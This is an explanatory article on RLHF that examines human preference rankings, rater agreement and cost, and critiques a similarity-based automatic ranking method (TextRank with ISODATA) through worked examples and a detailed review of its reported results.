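# Replacing Human Preference Rankings in RLHF with Automatic Ones: Agreement with Human Judgement and Self-Reinforcing Error

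## What do human rankings do in RLHF, and why replace them?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it for qualities that nobody can write as a formula, such as helpfulness or good tone. People compare answers, and a second model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI used RLHF to make InstructGPT. Their raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to those from the ordinary 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

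Collecting human comparisons is slow and expensive. In the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert notes that many teams new to the method skip human data and use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead. How much they lose depends on what human rankings would have contributed.

### From a ranking to a reward

Ouyang and colleagues give the example prompt "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career." The language model in training, called the policy, is a probability distribution over answers to this prompt. It has already learned from a large body of text and from some example answers written by people. Developers sample several answers from it, say four. A offers five concrete ideas, B offers five vague ones, C stops after three, and D just tells the user to resign. A rater ranks them A, B, C, D, from best to worst.

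That single ranking yields six pairs: A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D and C over D. In general, K answers yield K(K−1)/2 pairs. Ouyang and colleagues showed their raters four to nine answers at a time, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairs. Many of these pairs share an answer (A appears in half of the six above). When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the model trained on them overfitted in a single pass, meaning that it fitted its training examples at the expense of accuracy on new ones. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step fixed this.

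The model that learns from the pairs is the reward model. It is usually a language model whose last layer developers have swapped for one that outputs a single number, the score r. For each pair, training reduces this loss:

loss = −log σ(r(better) − r(worse))

Here r(better) is the score of the answer the rater preferred and r(worse) is the score of the other one. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability. The formula comes from the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, in which the probability that a rater prefers one item to another depends only on the difference between their scores. When the scores are equal, the predicted probability of the rater's choice is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores one point higher than the other, the probability rises to 73% and the loss falls to 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31. Training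 to reduce the loss therefore raises the score of whichever answer the rater preferred, relative to the other.

The formula uses only the gap between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), points out that pairwise data can identify only differences in reward. The order A, B, C, D doesn't show whether A is excellent or merely the least bad. Lambert adds that every answer in a comparison may be wrong.

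The size of a gap depends on how consistently raters choose the same way across many similar pairs. If they prefer concrete ideas to vague ones in 75% of comparisons, the best-fitting gap is log(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1. If they do so in 99%, it is about 4.6. Random mistakes narrow the gaps but don't change the order as long as they stay in the minority. A consistent mistake, such as always choosing the longer answer, produces a wide gap in the wrong direction, which looks the same in the data as a strong, genuine preference. Lambert lists several human habits that can reach the final model this way, including a preference for flattery and for longer answers.

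Human origin is no guarantee either. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, trained models on a dataset that infers preferences from the scores of Reddit comments. In all three model families they tried, the result fell below the untrained baseline, with an AI judge doing the scoring. They suspect that Reddit scores reflect humour and visibility as well as helpfulness, though the comments' forum style may also have done damage. (They used Direct Preference Optimization, which trains the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model. The dependence on the ranker is the same.)

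In the last stage of standard RLHF, the policy trains against the reward model. The aim is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where

- x is a prompt, y is an answer that the policy samples for it, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score;
- E stands for the average over many prompts and answers;
- π is the policy, and π_ref is a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage;
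- KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's answers, which is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability;
- β sets the price of moving away from the reference.

If training has made answer A ten times as likely as it was under the reference model, A incurs a penalty of β × log 10, or about 2.3β. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an OpenAI project on summarising Reddit posts, used a β of 0.05 for its final models, which makes the penalty about 0.12 points of reward. According to the paper, the penalty is there to make the policy less likely to collapse onto one kind of answer and to keep its output close to the sort of text the reward model was trained on.

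The usual algorithm for this stage is proximal policy optimization (PPO). It samples answers and scores them with the reward model rather than human raters. It then raises the probability of answers that did better than expected and lowers that of the rest, with a limit on the size of each step. Ouyang and colleagues had people rank answers to 33,000 prompts for the reward model, then ran PPO on 31,000 prompts without human labels. The policy then earns reward for repeating any mistake the raters made consistently.

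### How often do people agree with one another?

Replacing human raters requires a measure of how closely the replacement agrees with them. Suppose a second rater orders the four career answers A, C, B, D. The two raters differ only over B and C, so they agree on five of the six pairs, a pairwise agreement of 83%. Coin-flipping would give 50%. Their exact-order agreement on this prompt is zero because the two orders are not identical. Four answers have 24 possible orders, so guessing produces an exact match about 4% of the time. The two measures are easy to confuse, but an exact-order agreement of 25% is six times the chance level, whereas a pairwise agreement of 25% is much worse than chance.

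Kappa corrects for chance agreement and equals (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement), which here is (0.83 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.67. Chance agreement can exceed 50%, though. Two raters who each pick the newer model's answer nine times out of ten will agree 82% of the time by chance. This is why, in the study by Banerjee and colleagues, two AI judges could agree on 84% of helpfulness comparisons with a kappa of only 0.44, while a human and an AI judge who agreed on 76% had a kappa of 0.50.

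The 73 to 77% agreement rate often quoted for human raters comes from Stiennon and colleagues and combines two comparisons. Researchers agreed with one another on 73% of pairs of summaries, and the hired raters they had trained agreed with them on 77%. Across the training data, hired raters agreed with each other on 72%. Agreement varied considerably with difficulty. Researchers agreed with one another on about 80% of the easiest pairs, but only about 65% when both summaries came from a single policy that had already been through reinforcement learning. On pairs they had talked over, they agreed about 95% of the time. The 65% figure is probably the most relevant for a ranker that has to keep working late in training.

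Other projects report broadly similar agreement. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), authors and hired labellers picked the same best answer only 38 to 44% of the time, though chance agreement was 25%. Ouyang and colleagues report 72.6% agreement among the raters who produced their training data and 77.3% in a separate group. *TaP* (2025), which describes a system for generating preference data, reports almost 80% on 300 pairs. Banerjee and colleagues found 80% for helpfulness and 60% for summaries (kappas of 0.58 and 0.21), but with two raters and 50 items per task. With so few items, the 60% has a margin of error of roughly 14 points either way, so it is consistent with both coin-flipping and the older 73%.

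Some datasets look much more consistent than this. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more heavily, of 0.89 for a dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA. They collected three to five judgements per pair, kept the three that agreed best, and discarded pairs where even those three were far apart. The raters must have agreed less than 0.89 before this cleaning. For an earlier dataset in the series, *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after cleaning that included at least two human reviews of each annotation.

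People also disagree with themselves. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten people repeated their comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 cases. The figure was 74% where they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". The sample is tiny, and the option of calling a pair "about the same" probably lowers these numbers a little. Still, the result fits the argument of *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that RLHF assumes each rater has a preference to capture, when some raters' responses reflect a weak preference or none. Averaging over more raters recovers a majority view only where one exists.

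This noise limits how well any automatic ranker can score, but the limit can be higher than the rate at which people agree with each other. If raters are interchangeable and agree with each other 73% of the time, a ranker that always picks the majority's choice will match a single rater's label between 73% and 84% of the time. The figure is 73% if raters are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. It is 84% if every pair draws the same amount of dissent, since 0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73. An automatic ranker therefore doesn't need any special insight to score above the human-human rate.

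### Why replace the raters?

The most obvious reason to replace human rankings is cost. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a human-labelled pair costs $1.30, based on crowdworker spending on a 2022 dataset. A synthetic pair, for which models wrote the conversation and both answers and an AI judge chose between the answers, cost one to two cents. Their 105,000 synthetic helpfulness pairs cost $1,068 in total, compared with about $137,000 for the same number of human-labelled pairs. Nearly all of the $1,068 was spent on judging, because the judge voted 32 times on every pair.

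The ratio of human to AI label prices depends on which human price is used. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that built reward models from human and AI labels, gives $0.10 to $0.70 per human-annotated pair. At the low end, a human label costs only five to ten times as much as an AI label. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) estimated, in 2023 prices, $0.67 for a human label and $0.06 for one from GPT-4. Judging by these estimates, AI labels have since become several times cheaper, while human labels have not. The price per pair also doesn't cover everything a buyer pays for. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as small, with deliveries spread over six weeks and much of the early batches likely to be discarded.

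Collecting human rankings is also slow. Annotators for *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) needed 419 seconds to choose between two long answers to a deliberately hard question. At that pace, one person can make fewer than 70 comparisons in an eight-hour day. The Skywork team, with fewer than 20 annotators, produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. Delay matters more in RLHF than in most data collection because, as Lambert explains, rankings are most useful when the answers come from the current policy or a closely related one. The policy may have changed by the time the raters return a batch.

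The third argument for automation is that some answers take expertise to rank. Wang and colleagues required their raters to have a relevant degree for science questions and work experience in software engineering for code. As answers get harder to check, fewer people qualify, and the rest can only rank answers by how convincing they look. This argument is weaker than the other two, because a machine helps only if it judges the subject better than the available people do. Wang and colleagues knew of no evidence on how well language models acting as specialists compare with real ones, and they noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists in 2025.

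### Automatic rankers and where they enter training

Automatic rankers come in two families. Agreement-based ranking uses only the sampled answers. For the career prompt, it would measure how much each of the four answers has in common with the other three. If A, B and C all suggest finding a mentor and D does not, D comes last. This requires no knowledge of careers. One such pipeline scores answers with TextRank, an algorithm that gives higher scores to texts similar to many others, and groups them with ISODATA, a clustering method. A simpler version for questions with a short final answer, such as sums, is the majority-vote reward, which gives 1 to every sample whose final answer is the most common one and 0 to the rest. All of these methods assume that good answers resemble each other more than bad ones do.

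An AI judge is a language model prompted to choose the better of two answers. Lee and colleagues gave their judge instructions, a text and two candidate answers, then read off the probabilities it assigned to the outputs "1" and "2". Judges tend to favour an answer for its position, so the researchers repeated the prompt with the order reversed and averaged the two results. The averaged probabilities, such as 0.6 and 0.4, then served as a training label for the reward model. RLHF with such labels is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In their tests, people liked the resulting policies about as much as those trained on human labels.

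A human or automatic ranker can be used at different points in training. In the simplest arrangement, it ranks one batch of answers from the initial policy, a reward model learns from that batch, and the ranker is not used again. This keeps costs low enough for developers to afford a large and careful judge. But the policy's answers then drift away from the ones the reward model learned to score, a problem Lee and colleagues call staleness.

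Developers can instead redo the ranking every round. They train for a while, sample new answers from the improved policy, rank them, and fit a new reward model. Stiennon and colleagues did this with human raters, and Lambert mentions 14 such stages for Meta's Llama 2. This keeps the reward model up to date but repeats the slow ranking step, and the policy being trained generates the answers for its own next ranking.

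A live reward removes the stored ranking, and the ranker scores each answer as the policy produces it. In the version that Lee and colleagues tested, a judge rates an answer from 1 to 10. The reward is the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives to each and rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Majority voting can also run live, by repeatedly sampling a group of answers, counting the final results, assigning the reward and updating the policy. A frozen AI judge applies the same standard throughout training, but a majority vote depends only on the policy's current answers, so every update to the policy also changes what the next vote will reward.

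## How does a set of sampled answers become a ranking?

Yang and Kasneci (2024), in *Is Crowdsourcing Breaking Your Bank?*, describe a version of RLHF that uses no human rankings. For each question, their pipeline samples several answers from the policy, measures how similar they are, and ranks each answer by its similarity to the others, on the assumption that bad answers differ from one another. It then turns the ranking into pairs, fits a reward model to the pairs and trains the policy with PPO. The last two steps closely follow Ouyang and colleagues, so the method differs mainly in how it produces the pairs.

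### Sampling the answers and measuring likeness

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. Yang and Kasneci adjust that distribution twice before every draw. The first adjustment raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is a setting called temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Their temperature of 0.8 makes likely tokens somewhat likelier. The second adjustment, top-p sampling, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, here 0.95, and drops the rest.

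Suppose the model gives four possible next tokens probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. The temperature changes these to about 55%, 29%, 12% and 3%. The first three now total more than 95%, so the fourth is dropped, and rescaling leaves 57%, 30% and 13%. The aim is varied answers without the nonsense that very unlikely tokens can cause. A temperature below 1 reduces variety, so the variety has to come from sampling the same question repeatedly. Most of the sampled answers will be ones the policy already tends to give.

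Any kind of ranker could take over from here. *TUR-DPO* (2026), for instance, samples four answers per prompt with almost the same settings (a temperature of 0.7 and a p of 0.95), but has an AI judge put them in order. Yang and Kasneci use no judge. They pass each answer through Sentence-BERT, a model that turns a text into a vector, meaning a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. The likeness of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their vectors u and v:

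S = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The answers form a graph in which each answer is a node and every pair is joined by an edge weighted by their cosine.

Cosines of this kind are good at detecting a shared topic but much worse at detecting contradiction. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) notes that "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" get a high cosine. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives a more extreme example, using an embedding model other than Sentence-BERT. Two long sentences about grant funding, identical except that one added "very well", had a cosine of 0.96. Negating one sentence raised the cosine to 0.98. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) compared a headline with a paraphrase and with its negation, and most of the embedding models did not place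 the paraphrase clearly closer to the headline than the negation. Two contradictory answers can therefore count as strong agreement in the graph.

### Scoring the answers with TextRank

The next step uses an algorithm called TextRank to reduce these pairwise similarities to one score per answer. Mihalcea and Tarau introduced it in *TextRank* (2004) to pick keywords and summary sentences out of a document. They adapted it from PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages by the links between them. In one of their examples, a news report about a hurricane, sentences that share many words with other sentences score highly and go into the summary. They describe such a link as one sentence recommending another. Yang and Kasneci rank whole answers instead of sentences, and use Sentence-BERT cosines instead of shared words.

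A summary is supposed to represent its document, so a sentence that scores highly because it resembles the others is, by definition, close to what the user wants. A high score for a sampled answer means that the answer is representative of what the policy tends to produce, which doesn't necessarily make it good.

The score W of answer i is

W(i) = (1 − d) + d · Σ [S(i, j) / s(j)] · W(j)

where

- the sum runs over all the other answers j;
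- S(i, j) is the similarity of answers i and j;
- s(j) is the total similarity of answer j to all the others;
- d is the damping factor, which Yang and Kasneci set to 0.85, the usual value.

Every answer starts with a score of 1. The algorithm divides each answer's score among the others in proportion to their similarity to it, then sets each answer's new score to 0.15 plus 0.85 times what it received. It repeats this until the scores settle. The final scores also describe a random walk among the answers. At each step, the walk has a 15% chance of jumping to a random answer. Otherwise, it chooses the next answer with a probability proportional to its similarity to the current one. An answer's score is proportional to the time the walk spends on it.

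Take four new answers, A to D, to a single question. Their similarities are AB 0.9, AC 0.8, BC 0.7, AD 0.2, BD 0.1 and CD 0.3. A's total similarity is 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.2, or 1.9. B's is 1.7, C's is 1.8 and D's is 0.6. In each round, A receives 0.9/1.7 of B's score, 0.8/1.8 of C's and 0.2/0.6 of D's. Since all scores start at 1, A's score after one round is

0.15 + 0.85 × (0.53 + 0.44 + 0.33) = 1.26

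After enough rounds, the scores settle at the values in the last column.

| Answer | Total similarity | Score without damping | Score with damping |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9 | 1.27 | 1.23 |
| B | 1.7 | 1.13 | 1.10 |
| C | 1.8 | 1.20 | 1.18 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

The ranking is A, C, B, D. The scores need to settle first, because after the first round C, with a score of 1.28, is ahead of A. The pseudo-code in Yang and Kasneci goes through the answers only once, but they also give a limit of 1,000 iterations, so their program presumably repeats the calculation.

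### From the ranking to training pairs

A sample usually contains near-duplicates. Yang and Kasneci give the example of two tips for improving concentration, one about minimising distractions and the other about avoiding interruptions. Teaching a reward model to prefer one over the other would be pointless, so Yang and Kasneci group similar answers into clusters and keep one answer from each.

The clustering has to come after the ranking because, according to the paper, TextRank needs a substantial number of samples to work well. For example, suppose seven out of ten samples say the same thing and have a similarity of 1 to one another, while every other pair has a similarity of 0.2. Each of the seven has a total similarity of 6.6, and each of the other three has 1.8, so the majority answer wins. Clustering first would remove the repetition that TextRank measures. It would leave one representative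 of the seven alongside the three other answers, and all four would tie with a total of 0.6 each.

The clustering method is ISODATA, which Ball and Hall (1965) developed in *ISODATA, a Novel Method of Data Analysis and Pattern Classification*. The closely related k-means method requires the user to fix the number of clusters in advance, while ISODATA needs only a first guess. This suits sampled answers, since a multiple-choice question may produce four distinct answers and an open one many more.

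Memarsadeghi, Mount and colleagues (2007), in *A Fast Implementation of the ISODATA Clustering Algorithm*, set out the usual procedure. In each round, the algorithm

1. assigns every point to its nearest cluster centre;
2. removes clusters with very few points;
3. moves each remaining centre to the average of its points;
4. splits clusters that are too spread out, or merges clusters whose centres are close together.

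The pseudo-code in Yang and Kasneci differs from this in a way that affects outliers. It merges a cluster that is too small into its nearest neighbour, and splits one that is too large by separating the point farthest from the centre. (They also report a variance threshold of 0.05 for splitting, which doesn't appear in the pseudo-code.) Ball and Hall liked that their method isolated points lying almost alone, because an analyst could then study or discard them. Yang and Kasneci need to keep such points because they use stray answers as bad examples. If the minimum cluster size is set too high, a stray answer merges into a larger group and a more central answer represents that group, so the bad example is lost.

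In the four-answer example, suppose that ISODATA puts A and B together, keeps A as the representative, and leaves C and D in clusters of their own. The ranking is now A, C, D. Each pair consists of a higher and a lower answer that are at least a set number of places apart. A minimum distance of one place gives three pairs: A over C, A over D, and C over D. With a minimum of two, only A over D remains. The gap is meant to make it more likely that the two answers differ in quality. *TUR-DPO* takes nearly the opposite approach. It pairs the answer the judge rates best with a "hard negative", an answer to which the reference model assigns about the same probability, because the policy learns more from close calls. This makes sense only if the ranker is reliable on close calls.

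This step discards the scores. A beat C by 0.05 and D by 0.75, but both pairs enter the training data only as wins for A, so the reward model gets no information that A and C were nearly tied.

Before training, the pipeline also damages some of the lower answers on purpose, choosing one of three methods at random:

- deleting, replacing or inserting a random run of up to three words;
- adding a negation before a verb, or removing one if the answer already has it;
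- shuffling the sentences, if there is more than one.

According to Yang and Kasneci, this noise helps to ensure that the lower answer really is the worse one.

The remaining steps are standard. A reward model learns from the pairs with a logistic loss, and PPO trains the policy to raise the reward. The KL penalty's β is 0.5, ten times the value Stiennon and colleagues used for their final summarisation models. If the two reward models' scores have a similar spread, the policy here is much less free to move away from its starting model.

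### What if D is right?

Nothing in the calculation so far has depended on what the four answers were about. Suppose that the question was why summer is warmer than winter in Europe. A says that the Earth is closer to the Sun in summer. B says that the Earth's orbit brings it nearer the Sun at that time of year, and C that the Sun is closer, so its rays are stronger. D says that the Earth's axis is tilted, so sunlight strikes Europe more directly in summer. Only D is correct. (The Earth is in fact farthest from the Sun in early July.)

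The similarities stay the same, so the ranking does too, and the pair "A over D" goes into the training data. The reward model learns to score the misconception above the explanation. PPO then makes the misconception more likely, and the KL penalty limits this increase but doesn't reverse it. No later step checks whether D is true.

On a similarity graph, TextRank adds almost nothing to a simple tally. Mihalcea and Tarau claim that it goes beyond simple connectivity because a recommendation from an important sentence counts for more, but on this kind of graph that effect cancels out almost entirely.

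To see why, remove the damping, so that the formula becomes

W(i) = Σ [S(i, j) / s(j)] · W(j)

If each answer's score equals its total similarity, W(j) = s(j), the s(j) in the denominator cancels and the right-hand side becomes Σ S(i, j). This sum is s(i), the total similarity of answer i, which is also the left-hand side. Total similarity is therefore a solution, and in a graph like this one it is the only solution apart from a change of scale. An answer with high total similarity has more score to distribute, but it also splits that score among stronger connections, and the two effects cancel exactly. In the example, multiplying the total similarities by 4/6 gives the undamped scores in the table.

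The cancellation works because similarity is mutual: A is exactly as similar to D as D is to A. *Spectral centrality measures in complex networks* (Perra and Fortunato, 2008) states the long-known general result that a random walk on any undirected graph visits each node in proportion to its degree, or number of connections. On a weighted graph, the total weight of the connections replaces their number.

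Grolmusz (2012), in *A Note on the PageRank of Undirected Graphs*, proved that with the usual uniform random jumps, damped scores match the degrees exactly only if all nodes have the same degree. The difference is often small. *PageRank in Undirected Random Graphs* (2017) shows that for certain large random graphs, the damped scores approach a mixture of the jump probabilities and the degrees. The approximation also works well for the four answers here. Taking 0.15 plus 0.85 times each undamped score gives 1.23, 1.11, 1.17 and 0.49, all within about 0.01 of the true damped scores. Such a mixture pulls all the scores towards the average without changing their order.

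Only the small remainder can change the order. If the similarity of C and D rises from 0.30 to 0.39, A's total is still 1.90 and C's becomes 1.89, so a simple sum puts A first. Damped TextRank puts C first, with 1.21 to A's 1.20. D has so little similarity to anything that 57% of the score it passes on goes to C. Without damping, D's score would be low enough to offset this, but the flat 0.15 raises it, and C gets most of the increase. The algorithm therefore gives a small bonus to whichever answer is closest to the outlier. This helps if the outlier is right and hurts if it is gibberish, and TextRank has no way to distinguish the two cases.

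In *LexRank*, Erkan and Radev (2004) applied the same kind of random walk to summarisation, using sentences from groups of news articles. They weighted each vote by the standing of the voter, hoping to limit the effect of unwanted sentences that might "vote for each other". They also tested simply counting how many sentences each sentence resembled. LexRank's average score for word overlap with human-written summaries was higher than the simple count's on all four test sets, but always by less than 0.01 (for example, 0.374 against 0.371 on the main 2004 task). They concluded that it was hard to call the two methods significantly different and that simple counting may already be good enough.

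A sentence with a few strong connections can have a high total weight, which could explain an apparent counterexample from Mihalcea and Tarau. One sentence in their hurricane report has few connections but still scores highly, and human summarisers also considered it important. They were comparing TextRank with the number of connections, not with their total weight. Anyone who wanted to reproduce Yang and Kasneci's ranking could probably use total weight instead of TextRank, by adding up each answer's similarities, and get the same order except where two answers were nearly tied.

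### Graphs that record who won

*Rank Centrality* (Negahban, Oh and Shah, 2012) uses a random walk on a graph to turn many pairwise contests into a ranking. The nodes can be chess players, films or answers, and an edge between two nodes records how often each has beaten the other. At each step, the walk picks one of the current node's opponents at random and moves there with a probability equal to the opponent's share of wins between the two. Otherwise it stays put. The walk therefore drifts towards winners, especially those that beat other winners. It can identify the better answer if the edges contain that information.

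Suppose that someone who knows some astronomy compares the four answers about summer many times. D wins 90% of its comparisons with each of the others, and A, B and C are evenly matched. At A, the walker picks D a third of the time and then moves with a probability of 90%, so it goes from A to D in 30% of steps. At D, it goes to A in a third of 10% of steps, or about 3%. In the long run, the walker moves from A to D as often as from D to A, so it must be at D nine times as often as at A. The same holds for B and C, so it spends 75% of its time at D and about 8% at each of the others. This ranks D first, although it came last in the similarity graph.

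Negahban and colleagues proved that if the contests follow the Bradley-Terry model, which also underlies the reward model's loss, these visit shares approach the true Bradley-Terry strengths as the number of comparisons grows. On simulated data, their method was about as accurate as fitting the model directly by maximum likelihood, which is essentially what reward-model training does. Graphs built from comparisons are still in use. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) uses them to rank whole language models rather than single answers, including 46 models from a dataset of 140,000 human preferences.

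With only two answers, a similarity graph always produces a tie, because each answer's total similarity is its similarity to the other. TextRank therefore can't rank two answers, however good one of them is. In a comparison graph, a single comparison puts one ahead. Adding more answers to a similarity graph breaks the tie, but only in favour of whichever of the two is more similar to the added answers.

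Comparison graphs can be wrong too. If the person comparing the answers also believed that the Earth is closer to the Sun in summer, D would come last here as well. A better judge would fix that ranking, but the similarity graph doesn't take a judge's opinion as input. A more accurate embedding model would measure D's distance from the others more precisely, and D would probably still lose.

Yang and Kasneci then apply the logistic loss to their similarity ranking. This loss was designed for data in which somebody preferred one answer to another. In their pipeline, "A over D" means only that A had more in common with the rest of the sample than D did, but the loss handles it the same way.

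### The noise is a judgement too

The pipeline does contain some direct judgements of quality, in the rules for damaging the lower answers. Yang and Kasneci wrote those rules by hand, and each implies that a certain kind of edit makes an answer worse. A human labeller makes the same sort of judgement about one answer at a time, whereas the rules are applied to the entire dataset without anybody reading the answers.

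The claim is more reliable for some rules than for others. Inserting random words nearly always makes a text worse, but this mostly teaches the reward model to prefer fluent text. Shuffling sentences ruins a story or a step-by-step explanation but does little harm to a list of career tips. The negation rule is the riskiest because it assumes that the original answer was true. It can turn C into the correct statement that the Sun is not closer in summer, which the reward model would then learn to rank below A. The rule happens to help with D because it turns the correct explanation into a false one, so the pair no longer teaches the reward model that the truth is worse than the misconception.

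Negation is also where the rules add the most to the graph, since adding the word "not" barely changes cosine similarity. A reward model trained on similarity alone would get little signal to score an answer and its opposite differently. The edited pairs provide that signal, at least when the original answer was true.

Yang and Kasneci used policies of only about 125 million parameters, which make many obvious errors. They doubt that the three rules would improve large models much, because large models seldom make such errors. In their tests, adding the noise raised most of the automatic scores, so some of the method's success comes from hand-written rules rather than from agreement between answers.

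## Did the similarity ranking match human judgement, and did training on it help?

In early 2024, Yang and Kasneci tested their pipeline on two small models, GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and GPT-Neo (125 million). Training on the similarity ranking usually raised the policies' scores, though not on every measure. They also asked people to rank some answers and report that their reward model very often put the answers in exactly the same order. This agreement is hard to reconcile with other figures in the paper.

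### Training results

The policies answered prompts from three datasets. DailyDialog contains everyday conversations from websites for English learners, and the Cornell Movie-Dialogue Corpus contains conversations from more than 600 films. SQuAD v2.0 contains questions about Wikipedia passages, with answers taken word for word from the passage. Yang and Kasneci compared their method with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's parameters to imitate the answers in the dataset, and with three kinds of fine-tuning that adjust only a few parameters (Adapter, BitFit and LoRA).

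They scored the answers automatically. BLEU measures how many of an answer's sequences of one to four words also appear in a reference answer, such as the line that a film character actually spoke. METEOR matches single words and allows for different word endings. They describe GLEU as a measure of fluency. For SQuAD, they added exact match, the percentage of questions that the model answers correctly. The table gives selected results. Its last column includes what the paper calls noise, which is hand-written edits that damage some of the lower-ranked answers.

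| Dataset and model | Score | Full fine-tuning | Best competing method | Similarity ranking | Ranking plus noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog, GPT-2 | BLEU | 1.99 | 2.10 (LoRA) | 2.12 | 2.40 |
| DailyDialog, GPT-2 | METEOR | 9.82 | 10.98 (LoRA) | 10.52 | 10.77 |
| DailyDialog, GPT-Neo | BLEU | 2.03 | 2.52 (LoRA) | 2.26 | 2.33 |
| DailyDialog, GPT-Neo | METEOR | 10.86 | 11.92 (BitFit) | 11.27 | 11.78 |
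| Cornell, GPT-2 | BLEU | 7.75 | 7.88 (BitFit) | 8.93 | 10.12 |
| Cornell, GPT-2 | METEOR | 20.97 | 22.76 (BitFit) | 21.58 | 27.05 |
| Cornell, GPT-Neo | BLEU | 8.38 | 8.46 (BitFit) | 10.46 | 10.96 |
| Cornell, GPT-Neo | METEOR | 25.68 | 25.68 (full fine-tuning) | 23.28 | 23.83 |
| SQuAD, GPT-2 | Exact match | 52.6% | 54.4% (LoRA) | 55.6% | 56.8% |
| SQuAD, GPT-Neo | Exact match | 54.2% | 55.8% (LoRA) | 56.0% | 57.2% |

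Counting every BLEU, GLEU, METEOR and exact-match result in the paper, the method with noise beats all its competitors in 14 of 20 comparisons. The largest gains are for GPT-2 on Cornell, where BLEU rose from 7.75 with full fine-tuning to 10.12, and METEOR from 20.97 to 27.05. Both are increases of about 30%. The clearest loss is on the same dataset, where GPT-Neo's METEOR score fell from 25.68 to 23.83. (The paper's discussion also mentions a gain of about five points over BitFit in GPT-2's GLEU score on Cornell, but the published scores are 14.08 and 13.02, a gain of about one.)

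Many of these differences could be due to chance. The paper gives 95% confidence intervals for BLEU, GLEU and METEOR, and the method's interval is entirely above its best competitor's in only three of the 14 wins. All three are on Cornell, and in one the gap between the intervals is 0.04 points. The paper gives no intervals for exact match, but every exact-match figure is a multiple of 0.2%, which suggests a test set of 500 questions. If so, GPT-2's lead over LoRA is 12 questions, and each score has a margin of error of about four points.

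The exact-match scores may also be less impressive than they look. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD v2.0 by adding questions that the passage doesn't answer, where the correct response is to abstain. These make up about half of the development and test questions, so a system that always abstained would score around 50%. People score about 86%. Yang and Kasneci don't say whether they kept these questions. If they did, their policies, at 56 to 57%, did only slightly better than always abstaining.

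Without the noise, the method beats all its competitors in only 8 of the 20 comparisons. For GPT-2 on Cornell, the similarity ranking alone raised METEOR by 0.6 points over full fine-tuning, and the noise added another 5.5. For BLEU, the two contributed about 1.2 points each. The fifth column of the table, rather than the sixth, is therefore the relevant one for judging whether agreement between answers can replace human rankings.

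None of the policies in the comparison learned from human rankings. The competing methods all imitate the dataset's own answers, whereas this pipeline fine-tunes the policy and then adds a stage of reinforcement learning. Some of the gain could come from that extra stage, regardless of how the answers were ranked. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* had already shown in 2019 that a policy could be trained on human choices, with people picking the best of four sampled answers. Training a policy on human rankings of the same answers would have shown what the automatic ranking lost or gained, and training another on randomly ordered pairs would have shown whether the order mattered.

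### Does a higher BLEU score mean a better answer?

Suppose a film character asks "Are you coming tonight?" and the reference reply is "No, I have to work." The reply "Sorry, my sister is visiting" would be just as good, but its BLEU score would be close to zero because it shares no words with the reference. "No, I have to table" would score much higher. Scores of around 2 on DailyDialog mean that even the better policies produced very little that matched the reference replies.

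Researchers have long doubted such scores for conversation. In *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (2016), 25 volunteers rated how well replies fitted the conversation, from 1 to 5. The version of BLEU that Yang and Kasneci used, which counts sequences of up to four words, correlated very weakly with these ratings, if at all. *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (2026) reports that scores based on shared words also differed markedly from the judgements of people and AI judges in conversations tailored to a particular user.

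However, BLEU can do much better with good references. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, took pairs of chatbot answers that users had compared and picked the one with the higher BLEU score. With five references written by strong language models, BLEU chose the user's preferred answer 74.2% of the time, close to the 76.7% for an 8-billion-parameter reward model. With a single reference from a weak model, the figure fell to 60.9%, below the 65.1% from always choosing the longer answer.

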